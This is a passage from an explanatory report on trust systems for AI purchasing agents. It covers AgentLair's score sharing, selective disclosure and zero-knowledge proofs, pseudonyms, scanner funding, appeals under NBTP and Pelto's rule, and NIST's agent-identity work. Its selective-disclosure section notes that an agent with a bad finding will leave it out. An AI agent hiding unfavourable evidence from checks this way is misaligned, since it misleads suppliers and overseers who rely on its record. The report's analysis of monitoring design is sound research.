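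AgentLair keeps the raw records and by default shares only five fields with other companies: the score, a level, the confidence in the score, the time of calculation and the trend. This hides the manufacturer's records from its suppliers but not from AgentLair. When a supplier asks AgentLair's server whether an agent has reached a certain level, AgentLair also learns which companies are about to do business. NBTP's local checks avoid that disclosure.

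### Hiding the record while proving something about it

With selective disclosure, the verifier combines each finding with a random value, hashes each combination separately, and signs the list of hashes. The agent later reveals only the findings a supplier needs, together with their random values. For example, it might show that it made no requests for customer data but hide how many suppliers it contacted. This creates a new version of the selection problem, because an agent with a bad finding will leave it out. The supplier therefore has to name the findings it requires and treat a missing one as a failure.

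A zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else, can hide even more. An agent could use one to prove that its score is at least 70 without disclosing the score. The supplier should have to fix its threshold in advance, because if it can choose a new one each time, it can find a whole-number score between 0 and 100 in about seven questions.

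Proofs about the log itself are much harder to produce. To prove that none of 100 emails asks for a customer list, the manufacturer would have to make the language model that judges the emails part of the proof. This currently takes far more computing than running the model. The proof also can't show that the log is complete.

AgentLair plans to support zero-knowledge proofs but does not yet do so. CCTI, the research centre whose example of a manufacturer and a supplier appeared at the start, has a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a British research funding agency, to develop related techniques. CCTI wants to bind data to their sources and build proofs that disclose none of the underlying records. It hypothesises that such proofs will let agents reach agreements.

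Friedman and Resnick offer an older compromise, the "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. It gives a company one lasting pseudonym in each market:

1. The manufacturer creates a new key pair and disguises the public key with a random number.
2. It signs the disguised key with its real company key and sends it to an intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks that the company has no pseudonym in this market yet, and signs the disguised key.
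4. The manufacturer removes the random number, which leaves a valid signature on the new public key.

The intermediary knows that the manufacturer has a pseudonym but not which one, provided the manufacturer waits a while before using it. Suppliers know that the manufacturer can't get another pseudonym to escape a bad record. This limit also makes mistakes more serious, because a manufacturer whose record is wrongly damaged can't start again. The method is most useful for early enquiries, since suppliers will usually need the manufacturer's real name for actual orders.

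### Who measures, and who pays

Although NBTP's scanners must be independent of the agents' operators, the draft doesn't specify who pays them. At one cent per scan and one scan a minute, scanning the purchasing agent would cost about €100 a week, or €1 for each of its 100 actions.

If the manufacturer pays, a scanner has a reason to please it, and the manufacturer can switch to a more lenient one. If suppliers pay, each has a reason to wait for another to pay first, because anyone with the scanner's public key can use the resulting attestation. A common fund with scanners assigned at random would reduce both problems, though someone would have to run the fund. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the job of issuing pseudonyms to one intermediary, with a fixed fee, a deadline for each request and regular audits. Judging behaviour is harder to specify in such a contract than issuing one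 pseudonym per company.

The designers have their own interests. NirvanAI, the project behind NBTP, operates the reference version of its entry test. Pico proposes a standard that AgentLair's product already implements. The Linux Foundation's governance of TRACE is more neutral, but TRACE is a format for evidence, and others have to judge agents' conduct.

### Appealing a refusal

In NBTP, a manufacturer whose agent fails because of a faulty reading has no one to appeal to. The agent can retake the entry test and return as a newcomer, but it loses its reputation and the reading stays uncorrected. Because every supplier calculates its own score, the same mistake may affect 200 suppliers' scores, and the protocol has no message type for withdrawing a reading.

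The agent's main protection is Pelto's rule that scores without an empirically validated baseline may not be the only reason to revoke an agent or deny it service. A supplier with only such scores would need other evidence, such as a signed request for the supplier's customer list or a breach of a declared limit.

Pelto's rule doesn't specify who decides whether a baseline is valid, or how strong the additional ground has to be, so a supplier could cite almost anything as that ground. It also stops applying once a network has validated its baseline, even though a well-calibrated detector can still be wrong about most of the agents it flags when attacks are rare.

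A workable appeal would need four things:

- **A reason.** The supplier says which reading or rule led to the refusal.
- **The evidence.** Someone has kept the text or log entries behind it.
- **A different judge.** A person or a scanner with another method examines the evidence.
- **A correction.** The result reaches everyone who received the original reading.

The need for evidence conflicts with privacy. The scanner must delete the text, and then only the agent's operator has a copy. The operator can't prove that this is the text the scanner measured, because the signed attestation doesn't contain a hash of it. Adding a hash of the text combined with a random value would fix this without revealing the text.

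Appeals would also take time. The earlier example had 999 honest callers among 1,094 flagged ones. If half of the honest callers appealed and each case took ten minutes, reviewers would need about 83 hours and would have to decide for the agent almost every time. Restricting flagged agents to harmless tasks would give fewer of them a reason to appeal.

### Where NIST's work stands

Official work in the United States still focuses on identity and permission. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems with industry, published a draft concept paper. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project on agents. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on how organisations use agents and which standards they follow, and on identification,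 authorisation, auditing and defences against prompt injection.

Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. At least one asked for a check on conduct. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposes that agents need a behavioural safety certificate before acting in sensitive settings, and that insurers use it when setting terms.

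NIST's blog post based on the comments deals with more basic failures, such as people sharing their passwords with agents, keys that never expire and overly broad permissions. It also warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. It does not propose checking an agent's past behaviour.

According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), Galluzzo told a conference that NIST will look at consumer uses as well as business ones. More respondents wanted to extend existing standards to cover agents than to create new ones. NIST is starting with baseline requirements for identifying an agent, telling it from a person, and establishing who delegated a task to it.

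NIST has since posted a summary of the comments to an online resource hub. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE says it will release material and accept feedback on a rolling basis. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". NCCoE has not yet published a draft project description or decided whether to build a demonstration.
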